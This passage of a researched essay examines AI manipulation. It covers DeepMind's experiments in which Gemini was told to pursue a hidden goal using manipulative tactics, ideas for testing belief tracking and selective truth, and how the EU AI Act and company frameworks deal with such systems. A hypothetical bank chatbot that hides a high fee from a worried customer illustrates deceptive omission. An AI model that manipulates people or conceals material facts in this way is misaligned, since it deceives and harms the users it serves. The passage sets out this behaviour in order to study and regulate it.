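Developers can also test how a model behaves when it has a reason to manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, or read cards that favoured one side. The researchers measured whether people had changed their beliefs and whether they would act on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

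In one condition, researchers instructed the model to use particular manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but instructed it not to invent information or deceive anyone. A second model then searched the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies in the first condition and 8.8% in the second.

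Yet on public policy the two versions were about equally persuasive, and both did better than the cards. In the other subjects, the manipulative version did better on some measures, but how often the tactics were used did not consistently predict success. A developer who counted only suspicious phrases would therefore rate the more restrained version as much safer, even though it was about as persuasive on public policy and still had a hidden goal.

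The eight tactics do not include belief tracking or selective truth. A test for those would have to examine what the persuader leaves out. MindGames suggests a method, because the tester knows all the facts and what the target values, and so can calculate what the target would choose with full information. The test would measure how often the persuader leads people to a choice they would reject if they knew all the facts. Swapping the persuader's notes between participants, as in a trial to isolate belief tracking, would show whether an opponent model increases that rate.

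Such tests would need real people, which makes them expensive. Akbulut and colleagues' simulated dialogues had higher rates of manipulative tactics than the conversations with people did. Results also differed by country, with statistically significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, so a developer can't assume that a test in one country will predict results in another.

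### Controlling the release of trained persuaders

Han and colleagues promise a "careful and controlled release" of their models, with guidelines to discourage misuse. But their code is already public and training takes little compute, so someone with a dishonest purpose can train a similar model and ignore the guidelines.

A company that keeps its model on its own computers has more ways to prevent misuse. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists measures such as monitoring, user verification and account moderation. These measures could stop a customer who uses a leading model to deceive thousands of people, but they don't affect a model that runs on a private computer.

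Controlling the release of small persuaders would also be hard to justify on present evidence, because nobody has shown that ToMAP persuades people. If a direct trial showed that it did, researchers would have a strong reason to withhold both the training code and the finished model. Withholding them would slow imitators only briefly, because the published paper describes the method in detail.

### Rules in force in late 2026

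Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that it is an AI. It infers from his questions that he is afraid of losing access to his savings, so it recommends a fund and stresses that he can withdraw his money at any time. It doesn't mention the high annual fee, because customers with his concerns tend to decline once they hear about it. Everything the chatbot says is true, but it doesn't tell him that it is tracking his beliefs.

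The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation could cover models that adapt to a person's beliefs, but only if they cause that person significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to materially distort people's behaviour. The technique must also appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision.

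The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says it also covers unintentional manipulation. Elsewhere in the same series, the Forum gives the maximum fine for a breach as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Recital 29 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) also mentions techniques that people notice but can't resist, and gives virtual reality as one setting that could make them easier to use.

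A regulator might call the bank's omission deceptive, since it gives the customer a false impression of what the fund costs. The fee might count as significant harm if it consumed much of his pension, but not if it were only a few euros. A chatbot that used the same method to change his mind about a tax would probably fall outside the ban, because it would be hard to show that the change of opinion harmed him. A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, and it doesn't list loneliness as a vulnerability.

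Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The bank has already done that, and the British experiment suggests that such a notice barely affects persuasion.

The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, from 2005, fits the case better. It treats it as misleading to leave out material information that a consumer needs for a decision, even if everything the trader says is true. But it covers sales, so it doesn't protect against a political campaign that does the same.

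The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is aimed at the companies that develop the most powerful models. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting", and singles out long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. The definition doesn't require false statements, so it comes closer than the Act's ban to describing a model that tracks people's beliefs without telling them and says only true things. However, it covers only risks to large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

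The code does not ban such a system either. It commits developers to assess the risk and reduce it to a level they can justify as acceptable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers must always assess. The practical details of this assessment are still unsettled. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has been discussing which realistic scenarios to test.

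Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Alibaba or Meta, whose small models Han and colleagues trained. This part of the code would not cover those models anyway, because it applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-3B, which has about three billion parameters, on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, that training took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, or a thirtieth of the threshold.

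Companies' own frameworks also focus on very large harms. Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. In the April 2026 version, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. Google would then have to review its safeguards before releasing the model. The level could cover a powerful belief tracker even if it is truthful, but Google still describes the level as exploratory. The framework also allows Google to release a model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Google also considers whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public, which lets the least careful developers influence the standard.

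In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, leaving it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion either. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and using its services to manipulate or deceive people. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibited deceptive political uses and the targeting of voters.

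Rules about purpose can cover cases that rules about honesty miss. A campaign chatbot that silently tracked voters' beliefs and told them only true things would still break OpenAI's rule against campaigning. However, OpenAI would have to notice the violation, and the rule wouldn't apply if the campaign ran an open model on its own computers.
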